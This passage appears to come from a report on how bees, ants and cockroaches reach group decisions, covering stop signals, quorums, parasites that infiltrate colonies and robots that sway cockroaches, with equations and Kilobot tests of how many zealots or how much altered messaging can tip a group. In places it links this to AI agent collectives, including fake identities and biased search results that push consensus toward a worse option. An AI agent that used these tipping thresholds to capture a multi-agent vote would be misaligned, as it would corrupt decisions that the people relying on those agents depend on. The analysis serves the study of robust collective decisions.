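The team then recorded 109 dances on three more swarms and found that most of the 525 signals came near the end of a dance. Long dances did not draw many signals midway, as they would have if signals and endings had merely both become more likely as a dance went on. The team concluded that the signals cause the dancers to stop. The evidence for this is the timing of the signals, since the researchers recorded signals but did not deliver any.

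For the main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island off Maine with no natural nest sites and offered each swarm two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, then recorded which bees butted which. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the rival box and only 24 from scouts of their own, a far larger imbalance than the numbers of marked scouts could explain. How the bees recognized rivals is unknown. They may have used the dances or a difference in smell, but they probably did not use the paint, because unmarked bees had also received signals on the earlier swarms.

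Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to fly, the pattern disappeared. Dancers received 185 signals from rival scouts and 210 from scouts of their own box, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts in each group. At this stage the signals seem to stop all recruitment, so that the scouts are with the swarm when it leaves.

Two other swarms had only one box to consider. During the decision, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. We would expect this difference if the signals served mainly to suppress rivals.

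Stop signals can break a deadlock between equally good sites, which is a different problem from a scout's misjudgement. Two such sites can attract equal support indefinitely, and the swarm then never leaves. In the mathematical model that accompanies the experiment, a swarm stays deadlocked if its scouts convert one another directly, or if they give stop signals to every dancer they meet, whichever site she supports. If scouts target dancers for the rival site often enough, the swarm settles on one of the two sites at random. The experiment used identical boxes, so it could not show whether stop signals also help a swarm find the better of two unequal sites. The model predicts that the swarm will find it if the difference is large enough.

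### How many scouts are enough

A swarm also needs a way to tell that it has decided. Scouts might wait until every dancer supports the same site, or until enough bees have gathered at one site. Seeley and Visscher tested both possibilities with four swarms of about 7,500 bees each. They placed two nest boxes 250 metres from the swarm, each with a window that let an observer in a dark hut count the bees inside. Microphones in the cluster picked up the piping, and a video camera recorded the dances.

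Piping always began after at least 10 to 15 bees had gathered at one of the boxes. Unanimity among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping. One swarm twice began piping while its dancers were almost evenly divided. In another, nearly all the dances were for a single box, but piping started only when about 20 bees were there, and it stopped twice when the number fell to about 10. The researchers did not control the number of bees at the boxes, so these observations support the idea of a quorum but don't prove it. The evidence is firmer for rock ants. In an earlier study that Seeley and Visscher describe, researchers varied the number of ants in a single nest and found that the ants began carrying nestmates once about 9 to 17 were inside.

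Requiring unanimity lets any faulty member block a decision, which would be risky for bees. Seeley and Visscher point out that a single scout dancing vigorously for a poor site by mistake could keep the whole swarm waiting, exposed to rain and using up the sugar solution each bee carries.

In Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, any two quorums share members, which prevents conflicting decisions, but the insects' quorums need not overlap. Fifteen scouts at one site and fifteen at another may have no bee in common, so a swarm can reach a quorum at two sites at once.

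Seeley and Visscher saw a swarm take off while its scouts were divided between two nest boxes. When piping began on the swarm's second day, each box had at least 10 to 20 scouts, and dancers were advertising both. After takeoff, the cloud of bees split around a building, and the larger part moved about 40 metres towards one box, then stopped and turned back. In all three known cases in which a swarm took off with its dancers strongly divided, it split in the air and had to settle again. One of those swarms lost its queen and failed completely.

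### Choosing without comparing

The quorum explains when a colony commits to a nest, but not how it finds the better one when most of its members have seen only one. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, tested whether a colony needs any members that have seen both. They glued a radio tag half a millimetre across to every worker in six rock-ant colonies. Each colony then lost its old nest and could move to a dark nest, which rock ants prefer, or a bright one. A tag reader at each entrance identified the ant and opened a small magnetic door. Once an ant had entered one nest, the other nest's door stayed shut to her until the colony reached a quorum. In a control trial a week earlier or later, every ant in the same colony could enter both nests.

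| Distance between the nests | Comparison prevented | Comparison allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cm (three colonies) | All three chose the good nest | All three chose the good nest |
| 10 cm (three colonies) | One chose the good nest, two split | All three split |

No colony chose the poor nest outright in either kind of trial, and the median time before carrying began was 38 minutes in both. Six colonies are too few to rule out a small effect of direct comparison, but it is clearly not essential. Even in the control trials, where ants could compare the nests directly, only 13 of the 115 active ants entered both.

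The splits were probably due more to the apparatus than to poor judgement. A door took seven seconds to close and reset after letting one ant in, so an ant following a guide had to wait outside. When the nests were far apart, 86% of these followers later entered the nest their guide had led them to. Only 30% did when the nests were close together, and most of the others wandered into the wrong nest.

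The behavior of individual ants suggests how a colony can choose between nests without comparing them. Ants that had found the poor nest and could not enter the good one kept searching, and made about twice as many further visits as ants that had been free to switch. This fits a rule that Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) set out in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, in which each ant has its own fixed standard. If a nest seems to meet that standard, the ant accepts the nest and starts recruiting. Otherwise it keeps searching and remembers nothing about the nest it rejected.

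Their simulation of this rule reproduced the results of an experiment with a poor nest 30 cm away and a good one 120 cm away. Most of the real ants that found the good nest first stayed with it, while those that found the poor one first might stay or move on. The simulated ants did the same, although they could not compare nests. The match shows that the rule is enough to produce this behavior, but not that real ants use only this rule. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* reports growing evidence that individual ants can compare nests.

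The threshold rule also shows how much a quorum helps a colony reject a poor nest. In the simulation, ants accept the good nest on an average of 76% of visits and the poor one on 24%. Suppose 20 ants visit each nest and judge it independently. If one acceptance were enough to start the move, the poor nest would qualify more than 99% of the time. With a quorum of ten, the poor nest would qualify about 1% of the time and the good nest more than 99% of the time. But the quorum would not screen out an error that most visitors shared.

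With a quorum of 16, the poor nest would almost never qualify, but the good nest would also fall short more than half the time, and the colony would have to wait for more visitors. The wait can be long because leading nestmates one at a time is very slow, and *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* puts the time an ant takes to sense a quorum at about two minutes. When conditions are harsh, rock ants lower the quorum and may accept a worse nest.

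### Why it helps that members differ

Ants in the same colony seem to have different standards. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks had data from two trials for each of 38 ants that had visited the nests often enough to switch between them. Eleven switched, or tried to, in their first trial, and six of them did so again in their second. Of the other 27, only five did so in their second. The ants more prone to switching were not simply more active, so they may have been harder to satisfy.

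Such differences allow a group of yes-or-no judges to rank options. Suppose a hundred members choose between A, worth 1, and B, worth 0.8. If all of them accept anything above 0.7, they all accept both options, and their votes don't show which is better. If their standards are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.1 instead, 80 members accept A and only 40 accept B. The simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* show that larger groups are more likely to include some members whose standards fall between any two options.

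Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015) modeled a colony in which some ants accept either nest and the rest accept only the good one (*Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*). Equal numbers of scouts start at each nest. If the colony is infinitely large, the good nest always has more ants, so it reaches any quorum first. In a colony of 100, chance can put the poor nest ahead. Changing the quorum or the number of scouts then trades speed against both accuracy and cohesion.

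O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues also found benefits when they modeled colonies with the variation they had measured among real ants. They argue that differences among members matter more than the precise calibration of each one. The result comes from simulated colonies, and none of these experiments tested a real colony of identical ants for comparison. Still, it suggests that a collective of AI agents running on the same model with the same instructions would lack the variation found in ant colonies.

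### When a lone ant does better

Whether a colony judges better than its members can depend on how hard the choice is. Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, gave colonies and isolated ants the same choice between a dark nest and a brighter one, and varied the brightness of the second. Colonies chose the better, darker nest more often than lone ants did when the two were almost equally dark, but less often when the difference was large. In the easiest tests, lone ants chose the dark nest 90% of the time and colonies 80%, as Yong (2013) reports in *Madness of Crowds*.

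When a colony fails an easy test, the cause is the way it gathers support, not the ants' eyesight, since a lone ant that visits both nests nearly always sees which is darker. If many ants happen to find the bright nest early, they may fill the quorum there before any ant has recruited to the dark one. Sasaki told Yong that the ants at the bad site then have "no information at all about the existence of the much better alternative".

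The same positive feedback that helps a colony distinguish two similar nests causes this mistake. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* (Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié, 2012) describes this feedback in foraging ants that can reach food by either of two identical branches of a bridge. A few more ants happen to take one branch, their scent attracts others, and soon most of the traffic uses that branch. Feedback amplifies any early difference, whether it reflects quality or luck. The risk of amplifying luck is worth taking when the options differ only slightly in quality, but it brings no benefit when a single ant could easily see which is better.

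Colonies have an advantage in choices that confuse individuals. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) raised the number of nests on offer from two to eight. Lone ants stopped favouring the better nests and chose at random, but colonies still favoured them. An individual's choice can also be distorted by a decoy, an option that resembles one of the others but is slightly worse, and so makes that one look good. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that decoy nests had no effect on 26 colonies that were otherwise evenly divided between two nests. A decoy cannot sway an ant that judges each nest against its own standard instead of comparing nests.

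Some apparent errors may be preferences that the whole colony shares. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, ten colonies, each with 14 to 35 workers, faced six pairs of nests that differed in brightness, height or entrance width. The researchers defined the better nest in each pair by the features that earlier studies had shown acorn ants prefer. Where the nests differed in brightness, colonies almost always chose the dark one.

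In one pair, both nests were bright, and the supposedly better one was taller but had a wider entrance. Only half the colonies moved, and all of those chose the other nest. Both nests had the same volume, so the shorter one had more floor space, which the ants may have wanted. If so, they chose correctly and the experiment's definition of accuracy was wrong. Otherwise, the colonies made an error that no quorum could have caught.

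The study's main result is that accuracy rises with the number of differences between nests. This is also hard to separate from the effect of brightness, because the nests differed in brightness in both pairs with three differences and in neither pair with one.

### Second chances and honest errors

Insects can rely on small quorums and hasty feedback partly because they can often undo a bad decision. The swarm that split in the air at 12:04 regrouped, resumed dancing, and by 13:13 had taken off again, this time moving successfully to one of the boxes. Ant colonies that split between several nests can also reunite. Doering and Pratt, in *Symmetry breaking and pivotal individuals during the reunification of ant colonies*, found that they do so even when the nests are identical and quality gives them no reason to choose one over the other.

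The insects in these experiments also shared an interest in finding a good home quickly, and their mistakes were honest. Some of their safeguards would still help against a member that exaggerated on purpose. A recruit that inspects a poor site will notice that it is poor, whatever the recruiter's reason for praising it. But fading support helps only if members eventually stop promoting their site, and a zealot would not. A dancer that receives a stop signal also cannot tell from it whether the sender's own site is good.

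The quorum is also vulnerable, because it depends on how many members are present at a site, whether or not they approve of it. In experiments on ants, visitors that have not accepted a nest also count towards its quorum. Seeley and Visscher suggest that scout bees judge numbers by sight or by how often they bump into one another. If so, fifteen bees that lingered at a poor site for any reason would count as much as fifteen that approved of it.

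## Experiments in which insect groups were misled or infiltrated

Cockroaches rest longer in a shelter when others are there, so an insect can influence the group by staying put. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, used this to test whether a few robots could change where a group settles. The robots all favoured the same shelter, so their influence did not partly cancel out as the errors of honest scouts do.

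### Four robots among twelve cockroaches

The researchers placed 16 American cockroaches in a circular arena one metre across and filmed them for three hours. Two plastic discs hung just above the floor as shelters, each with room for the whole group. Cockroaches prefer the dark, so the researchers made one shelter more attractive by darkening it with an extra layer of red film. In the mixed groups, four robots replaced four of the cockroaches.

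The robots covered about twice the area of a cockroach and were a different shape. Cockroaches recognize one another mainly by a blend of waxy chemicals on the body. The team extracted this blend from males and wrapped each robot in filter paper that carried it at the concentration found on a live insect. Cockroaches that met a scented robot stayed in contact for an average of 7.5 seconds, not significantly less than the 9.5 seconds they spent with one another. They left an unscented robot after 2.5 seconds.

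The insects entered both shelters equally often, so the outcome depended on how soon they left. A cockroach alone under the lighter shelter had a 6.6% chance of leaving in any given second, but when six were there, each had a chance of only 0.3%. Halloy and colleagues describe the leaving rate with the formula

$$Q=\frac{\theta}{1+4193\left(\frac{x+r}{30}\right)^2}$$

Here $x$ is the number of cockroaches in the shelter, $r$ is the number of robots, and 30 is the number of cockroaches that fit. The constant $\theta$ is 0.44 per second for the darker shelter and 0.544 for the lighter one. By this formula, eight insects in the lighter shelter leave slightly less readily than seven in the darker one. One extra companion can therefore outweigh the difference in shelter quality, and the experiment used four robots.

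In the first experiment, both shelters were dark and the robots, like the cockroaches, preferred the dark. The mixed groups made a clear choice in 28 of 30 trials. The researchers then made one shelter lighter and programmed the robots to prefer it. About three-quarters of the trials ended in a clear choice, with or without robots. Cockroach-only groups chose the lighter shelter in 27% of those trials, and mixed groups chose it in 61%.

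In the other 39%, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter. The robots also stayed longer where they had company, so they were not zealots. Whenever a mixed group made a clear choice, robots and cockroaches ended up together, so the robots made the group less accurate but did not split it. They made up only a quarter of the group, below the one-third bound for Byzantine agreement.

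The robots' preference was stronger than the cockroaches'. Robots left their preferred shelter at 38% of the rate at which they left the other shelter, compared with 81% for the cockroaches. Robots with a weaker preference might have had less effect.

In a separate test that came closer to using a zealot, the same team put a motionless scented robot under one shelter and an unscented one under the other, then released ten cockroaches. In more than 66% of 24 trials, at least 80% of the insects ended up with the scented robot.

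The same formula applies to the running case, where A is the darker shelter, B is the lighter one, and each has room for everyone. If the ninety uncorrupted members start evenly divided, those at B leave at a rate about 24% higher than those at A, so A gains members. If ten zealots then settle at B, the uncorrupted members there leave at a rate about 17% lower than those at A, and B gains members instead.

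Ants and honeybees are probably harder to mislead in this way, because their recruits inspect a site before they promote it. In Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds*, Halloy said that cockroaches suited the experiment better than ants or bees because their social structures are simpler.

### Ants that trust their memories

An ant's own memory can also mislead it. Rock ants visit possible nests while their old one is still intact, and what they learn may be out of date by the time the colony has to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes two experiments on how much the ants rely on these memories.

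In one experiment, 16 ant colonies could explore a nest for a week before they had to move. The researchers then replaced it with an identical clean one, so the ants had no scent to follow and could rely only on memory. In all 16 colonies, the first ant to arrive went on to recruit, and in six of them she began carrying nestmates before any other ant had entered. When colonies did not know the nest, six of the first arrivals never recruited.

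In the other experiment, the researchers recorded each ant's visits to a nest before the move. They then estimated her chance of carrying nestmates there when she found it empty:

| Earlier visits to the nest | Chance of carrying without seeing a nestmate there |
|---|---|
| 37 or more | 89% |
| 17 to 36 | 23% |
| 16 or fewer | 0% |

Ants waited for others when they had little experience of a nest, but relied on themselves when they had a lot. Frequent explorers were no quicker to accept an unfamiliar nest, so boldness alone does not explain the difference.

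The remembered nests were still good, so these experiments did not test what happens when a memory is wrong. Experienced ants go inside a nest before they commit to it, but in the first experiment the first arrivals spent only about half as long inside as ants that did not know the nest. Their shorter visits would probably make them more likely to miss a recent change for the worse.

The same researchers also simulated colonies with conflicting memories, in which some informed ants knew one nest and the rest knew another, equally good one. When no more than 75% of the informed ants knew the same nest, greater self-reliance made colonies decide faster but split more. It improved cohesion only when at least 87.5% knew the same nest.

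The most self-reliant ants also have the most influence, because they tend to recruit before the quorum is reached, and later ants then commit to the nest regardless of their own assessment of it. *Differential response by tandem leaders and followers to landmark-rich and landmark-poor environments* reports that over repeated moves, the most successful guides form a "stable oligarchy" that controls the flow of information. A colony without a leader may still depend heavily on a few members, and a false belief in one of them would do more harm than in an average ant.

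Followers can sometimes check a guide against their own knowledge. *Follower ants in a tandem pair are not always naïve* describes an experiment on an Australian species in which researchers interrupted ants that were following a guide to food. In nearly half of the pairs, the follower then headed straight for the goal, so she must already have known the way.

Colonies can also correct outdated information about food. *Linear recruitment leads to allocation and flexibility* describes an experiment in which colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a relative of the rock ant, sent more foragers to the better of two feeders. When the researchers switched the feeders' quality, the colonies moved foragers to the one that was now better. These ants guide nestmates one at a time, so recruitment grows only in proportion to the number of guides. A scent trail can attract ants more than proportionally,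 which would make it harder for a colony to abandon a feeder that is no longer the better one.

### When a mistake helps the colony

Ohlinger and Sasaki (2026), in *How miscommunication can improve collective performance in social insects*, argue that communication errors can benefit foraging under certain environmental conditions. Their main example is tandem running, in which one ant leads another to food she has found. The leader often loses her follower, who may then find food the leader missed. Jeanson and colleagues describe a similar argument that ants that lose a scent trail or take a wrong turn may discover richer food or a shorter path, so there could be an optimal level of error.

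Suppose 20 recruits set out for a known food source, and each one that strays has a 10% chance of finding a richer source nearby. The colony's chance of finding the richer source is 41% if five stray and 65% if ten stray. If all 20 stray, the chance is 88%, but none reach the known food. Some straying therefore helps the colony if better food is likely to be nearby and getting lost does little harm. It helps less when the colony is moving to a new nest, since all the insects have to end up in the same place.

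Honeybees make large errors too. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* analysed the dances of 24 foragers and found that nearly every forager pointed more than 60 degrees away from the food at least once. The errors were scattered around the true direction, so the dances together were still informative. A deceptive dancer that always pointed 60 degrees to the left of the food would send all her recruits to the same wrong place, without the wider search that scattered errors can produce.

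### How parasites pass as nestmates

Infiltrators in nature face the same scent test as the robots did. Social insects generally recognize nestmates by cuticular hydrocarbons, which *The Exocrine Chemistry of the Parasitic Wasp Sphecophaga orientalis* describes as compounds in the waxy outer layer that keeps the body from drying out. Workers compare the scent of each insect they meet with a learned pattern for their own colony and often attack those that do not match. They cannot use this scent to check whether a recruiter from their own colony is giving accurate information.

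Social parasites get another colony's workers to raise their young. According to *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens in Colonies*, a parasitic ant queen enters the host nest soon after mating, then kills the resident queen, expels her, or lives alongside her.

Some parasites acquire the host colony's scent before entering the nest. A queen of the ant *Polyrhachis lamellidens* mounts host workers and rubs their entire bodies, which *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* describes as preparation for the invasion. *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms* (Casacci, Barbero and colleagues, 2021) describes a parasite that deceives its hosts with both scent and vibrations, and whose pupae the host workers rescue before their own colony's brood.

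Slave-making ants steal brood from other nests, and the workers that develop from it are misled about which colony is theirs. They emerge in the raiders' nest, learn there which ants to treat as nestmates, and raise the raiders' brood, as *Do host species evolve a specific response to slave-making ants?* explains.

A parasite can also turn the workers against a legitimate member. Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers housed a parasitic queen overnight with a few host workers and cocoons, so that she took on the colony's scent. Once inside the nest, she sprayed the host queen with a fluid that was probably formic acid, which these ants treat as a sign of danger. A parasitic *Lasius orientalis* queen sprayed her host about 15 times over 20 hours, and the workers killed their own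 queen after four days. A *Lasius umbratus* queen needed only two sprays to provoke an immediate and fatal attack. In both cases the workers then accepted the parasite. Their readiness to attack anything that smells of danger protects the colony from ordinary threats, but it also let the parasite remove her rival.

One successful invasion may make the next easier. *Born in an Alien Nest* found that workers in parasitized bumblebee colonies were less aggressive than those in other colonies. The parasite may have killed the most aggressive workers, or the survivors may have got used to a foreign scent.

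### How colonies remove cheats

Colonies also have to deal with cheats among their own members. *Queen execution in a monogynous ant* explains that workers of many species can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Laying workers do less of the colony's other work, and queens and fellow workers often stop them from laying, a behaviour known as policing.

Some of the best measurements of how quickly a colony removes cheats come from the Cape honeybee of South Africa. Its workers can enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, develop a queen-like scent and lay eggs that become more females like themselves. The host queen disappears and the colony eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) describes an experiment on four host colonies of about 3,000 bees. Each colony received newly emerged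 workers of three kinds, with 50 parasites from a single, nearly clonal line, 50 ordinary Cape workers, which can also become parasites, and 50 harmless workers of the hosts' own subspecies from another colony. After ten days, the researchers removed any introduced bees that were left, waited 36 hours and repeated the test with new ones.

| Introduced workers | Average daily loss, first test | Average daily loss, second test |
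|---|---|---|
| Clonal parasites | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Other Cape workers | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| Harmless workers | 13.8% | 21.3% |

More than 90% of the clonal parasites were gone within 24 hours, whereas a Cape worker needs an average of 6.5 days before she can lay eggs. Most had not yet produced much of the queen-like scent, so the hosts must have recognized them by something else, perhaps the hydrocarbons on their bodies. Neumann and Pirk suggest that the colonies learned from the first test. Harmless workers disappeared faster too, so the hosts might also have become more aggressive in general, but the losses of parasites rose by more.

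A colony that rejects strange workers quickly also loses some harmless ones. The figures count every death, so some of these bees may have died of other causes. *Specific recognition of reproductive parasite workers by nest-entrance guards* adds that rejecting an intruder takes time and energy and can injure or kill the defender.

Even removing most infiltrators may not be enough when one survivor can do great damage. Cape honeybees have destroyed thousands of host colonies a year since 1990, and all the parasitic workers in the hosts' range descend from a single worker.

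### Shared interests and the choice of a nest

Insect colonies evolved as groups of relatives, and almost every member benefits from a good nest. A scout therefore has little to gain by advertising a bad one, and natural selection would have shaped the rules of nest choice mainly to cope with honest mistakes. Conflict over who lays eggs does little to change this, because a worker that lays eggs also needs a good nest for her sons. On this view, the success of ants and bees gives little reason to expect the same rules to work against deceptive members.

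Insect societies, however, have a long history of attack by parasites, so they did not evolve with only honest members. Parasites exert strong selection on their hosts, and *Do host species evolve a specific response to slave-making ants?* describes the likely result as an arms race in which each side adapts to the other. *Fine-tuned intruder discrimination favors ant parasitoidism* reports that ants have evolved behavioural, physiological and immune defences, some in individuals and others at the level of the colony.

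However, the attacks and defences in these studies mostly concern who may enter the colony and who may reproduce. A parasitic queen who has taken over a colony shares its nest, and her young depend on its workers, so she would also suffer if the colony moved somewhere worse. Parasites have therefore put colonies under strong selection pressure to recognise intruders, but under little pressure to evolve checks on whether an accepted member is promoting the best nest.

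The cockroach robots were disguised as group members, as parasites often are, but their purpose was to change the group's choice of home, which parasites rarely try to do. Once the robots had the right scent, the insects counted them as companions, much as a group of AI agents might count votes from fake identities.

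## Mathematical models of the insects' rules under attack

Cockroaches count robots as companions, and bees stop dancing after enough stop signals. Both rules are simple enough to write as equations. Zakir and colleagues wrote equations for direct-switch, in which a member adopts a conflicting opinion at once, and cross-inhibition, in which it first becomes undecided. They added a term for misleading information. The equations assume a very large group in which any member may hear from any other, so chance does not affect the outcome.

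### The two equations

Options A and B have qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, with A at least as good as B. The shares of members that support them are $a$ and $b$. Each time a member updates its opinion, it hears an ordinary message from another member with probability $1-\eta$. With probability $\eta$, it instead receives information that does not depend on the group's opinions. A share $\eta_a$ of this information favours A, and the remaining $\eta_b=1-\eta_a$ favours B.

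For direct-switch, the share supporting A changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-\eta)(q_a-q_b)\,ab+\eta(\eta_a b-\eta_b a),\qquad b=1-a$$

The first term describes ordinary messages. The product $ab$ measures how often supporters of different options meet. A's supporters send messages at rate $q_a$ and B's at rate $q_b$, so A gains supporters in proportion to the difference. The second term describes the disturbance, which turns B's supporters to A at rate $\eta\eta_a$ and A's supporters to B at rate $\eta\eta_b$. When the options are equally good, the first term is zero and nothing opposes the disturbance, so even a rare disturbance pulls a large group towards a fixed mix of opinions.

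Cross-inhibition has a third group, the undecided members, whose share is $u=1-a-b$. Two equations are now necessary:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-\eta)\,a(q_a u-q_b b)+\eta(\eta_a u-\eta_b a)$$

$$\frac{db}{dt}=(1-\eta)\,b(q_b u-q_a a)+\eta(\eta_b u-\eta_a b)$$

In the first equation, $q_a au$ is the rate at which A's supporters recruit undecided members, and $q_b ab$ is the rate at which B's supporters make A's supporters undecided. The disturbance moves undecided members to A at rate $\eta\eta_a$ and makes A's supporters undecided at rate $\eta\eta_b$. The second equation has the corresponding terms for B.

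Under cross-inhibition, a lead grows even when the options are equally good. If 50 members support A, 30 support B and 20 are undecided, meetings between opponents remove the same number of supporters from each side, but the undecided members join A and B in the ratio 5 to 3, so A's lead widens. This growth can outweigh a good deal of disturbance.

### One term for three kinds of disturbance

In the equations, $\eta$ is the fixed share of updates that draw on a source the group cannot influence, whether zealots, altered messages or independent discovery. With $z$ zealots among $N$ members, the next message comes from a zealot with probability $\eta=z/N$, and $\eta_b$ is the share of zealots that push B. When an attacker intercepts messages, $\eta$ is the share it rewrites. When members sometimes look for themselves instead of listening to others, $\eta$ is how often they do so, and $\eta_b$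 is how often they come across B.

d'Amore, Clementi and Natale (2020), in *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions*, proved that noise and zealots are equivalent for cross-inhibition without option qualities. If noise replaces a share $p$ of the messages among $n$ members, the group behaves exactly like a noiseless one with $pn/(1-p)$ extra members that never change. The proof matches the two groups step by step. In the enlarged group, a member picks a stubborn partner with probability $p$, and that partner's opinion takes the place of the altered message. Ninety members who hear "B" in place of a tenth of their messages are therefore equivalent to ninety members plus ten zealots for B.

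Independent discovery can have the same effect as zealots even when no member is corrupted. Suppose a hundred honest agents each rely on a web search for one update in ten, and the results always favour B. If they treat the results like messages from other agents, the equations are the same as for ten zealots. But the group would have to fix the search, since there are no zealots to expel.

The equivalence holds for averages in a large, well-mixed group, but Zakir and colleagues warn that it may hide differences that matter in small groups or groups spread out in space.

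They also distinguish two types of disturbance under cross-inhibition. In type 1, which the equations above describe, a committed member that receives conflicting information becomes undecided, as it would after any other conflicting message. In type 2, it adopts the new opinion at once. Zealots and altered messages produce type 1, because a member cannot tell a zealot's message or an altered one from an honest one. An agent that trusts its own discoveries over its peers' messages would follow type 2.

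### Ten zealots for B

In the running case, $q_a=1$, $q_b=0.8$ and $\eta=0.1$, and all the disturbance favours B. The shares $a$, $b$ and $u$ refer to the ninety uncorrupted members. The direct-switch equation becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt}=a\,[\,0.18(1-a)-0.1\,]$$

The bracket is zero when $1-a=0.1/0.18$, or $a\approx0.44$. If any of the 90 support A at the start, about 40 end up supporting A and 50 supporting B. The zealots raise B's total to 60, so neither option reaches the quorum of 80.

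For cross-inhibition, the number of A's supporters holds steady when $0.9(u-0.8b)=0.1$. Substituting this into the equation for B gives

$$2.44b^2-0.711b+0.0123=0$$

The smaller solution is $b\approx0.019$, with $a\approx0.856$ and $u\approx0.126$. This is a stable majority for A, in which 77 of the ninety support A, 11 are undecided and 2 support B. The larger solution, with $a\approx0.40$ and $b\approx0.27$, is unstable, and the group moves away from it in one direction or the other. In the other stable outcome, all ninety support B.

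The starting split determines which stable outcome the group reaches. From an even start of 45 against 45, both sides at first lose supporters at nearly the same rate, because the zealots make up for the weaker signals of B's honest supporters. The pool of undecided members grows, and the zealots recruit from it only for B. The group ends up unanimously supporting B, the worse option. A wins only if it starts with at least about 57% of the ninety, or roughly 51 members against 39.

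The outcome also depends on the number of zealots:

| Zealots for B, in a group of 100 | Direct-switch: honest members for A | Cross-inhibition, A far ahead at the start: honest members for A | Cross-inhibition, even start: winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | A |
| 5 | 74% | 94% | A |
| 10 | 44% | 86% | B |
| 14 | 19% | 72% | B |
| 15 | 12% | 0% | B |

Under direct-switch, support for A falls gradually. Four zealots are enough to keep it just below the quorum, and it reaches zero at $\eta\approx0.167$. Under cross-inhibition, 62% of the honest members still support A just before its majority suddenly disappears at $\eta\approx0.149$. At that point, one more zealot is enough to make the group unanimous for B. With type 2 disturbance, A's majority would disappear at about $\eta=0.08$.

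The two rules therefore fail in different ways. Direct-switch leaves the group divided, which is visible in the vote count. Zakir and colleagues suggest that such a slim majority could usefully warn a human operator that a choice is difficult. Cross-inhibition can produce a large majority for the wrong option, which a vote count would not distinguish from a good decision. The quorum makes this worse, because B clears the required 80 votes by twenty, while the stable majority for A is only 77, though random fluctuations would probably bring A to 80 at some point.

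### Tests with simulated and real robots

Zakir and colleagues tested the equations with 100 simulated Kilobots, small robots that move at a centimetre per second and exchange infrared messages over about ten centimetres. In the basic task, the robots had to decide which of two colours covered more of the floor. Each robot sampled the floor for an average of 100 seconds, then advertised its colour for a time proportional to that colour's estimated quality. It then updated its opinion from a neighbour's message or, with probability $\eta$, from the colour beneath it.

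Direct-switch produced a stable majority for the more common colour only up to $\eta\approx0.05$ when the tiles were split 52 to 48, and up to about 0.1 when they were split 55 to 45. Cross-inhibition kept a clear majority for one colour or the other up to about 0.4 with type 1 disturbance and 0.17 with type 2.

The figure of 0.4 follows from the equations for two equally good options and an evenly split disturbance. In a deadlock, a third of the members support A, a third support B and a third are undecided. A small lead grows at rate $(1-\eta)/3$, because the larger side recruits more of the undecided, and shrinks at rate $\eta/2$, because that side loses more supporters to the disturbance. The two rates are equal at $\eta=0.4$. This limit concerns only indecision. In the running case, the group still reaches a clear majority when $\eta$ is between 0.15 and 0.4, but always for B.

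The results for accuracy were less one-sided. Zakir and colleagues counted a run as accurate if at least 75% of the swarm supported the better option within the time limit. Direct-switch was more accurate than cross-inhibition in some cases where disturbance was rare and favoured the worse option. But its majorities were weak. The swarm hovered around an uneven split and occasionally passed 75% by chance, so the time to a decision varied widely.

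Stronger inhibition seems to sharpen this trade-off. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2025) replaced the usual proportional response to inhibitory signals with a non-linear one. Simulated groups then reached a firmer consensus faster but identified the best option less reliably.

Cross-inhibition was also faster in most of the conditions that Zakir and colleagues tried, especially when the disturbance favoured the worse option. Its decision time barely changed as the group grew from 50 to 250 members, whereas direct-switch slowed. Larger groups using cross-inhibition were more accurate too, since they were less likely to drift into the wrong majority by chance. These results do not account for physical crowding, which can slow a real swarm.

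The team also tested more than two options. With more than three, direct-switch rarely produced a sizeable majority once there was any disturbance. Cross-inhibition did about as well with three or five options as with two when $\eta$ was below 0.15. Above that, when the disturbance was spread evenly over the options, cross-inhibition deadlocked sooner the more options there were.

The team then ran 24 trials with 50 physical Kilobots in an arena one metre square. Half the robots started with each colour, and a trial ended when 70% had supported the same colour for a minute, or after 20 minutes. There were three trials for each combination of rule, quality ratio (0.66 or 0.92) and disturbance, which was either balanced or favoured the worse option by 70 to 30. All trials used type 2 disturbance, the harder kind, at $\eta=0.05$.

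The final splits roughly matched the equations and simulations, even though real robots make errors in movement and communication. Three trials per combination are enough to confirm a trend but too few to show how often either rule fails. The disturbance came from the robots' own readings of the floor, so these trials included no zealots or altered messages.

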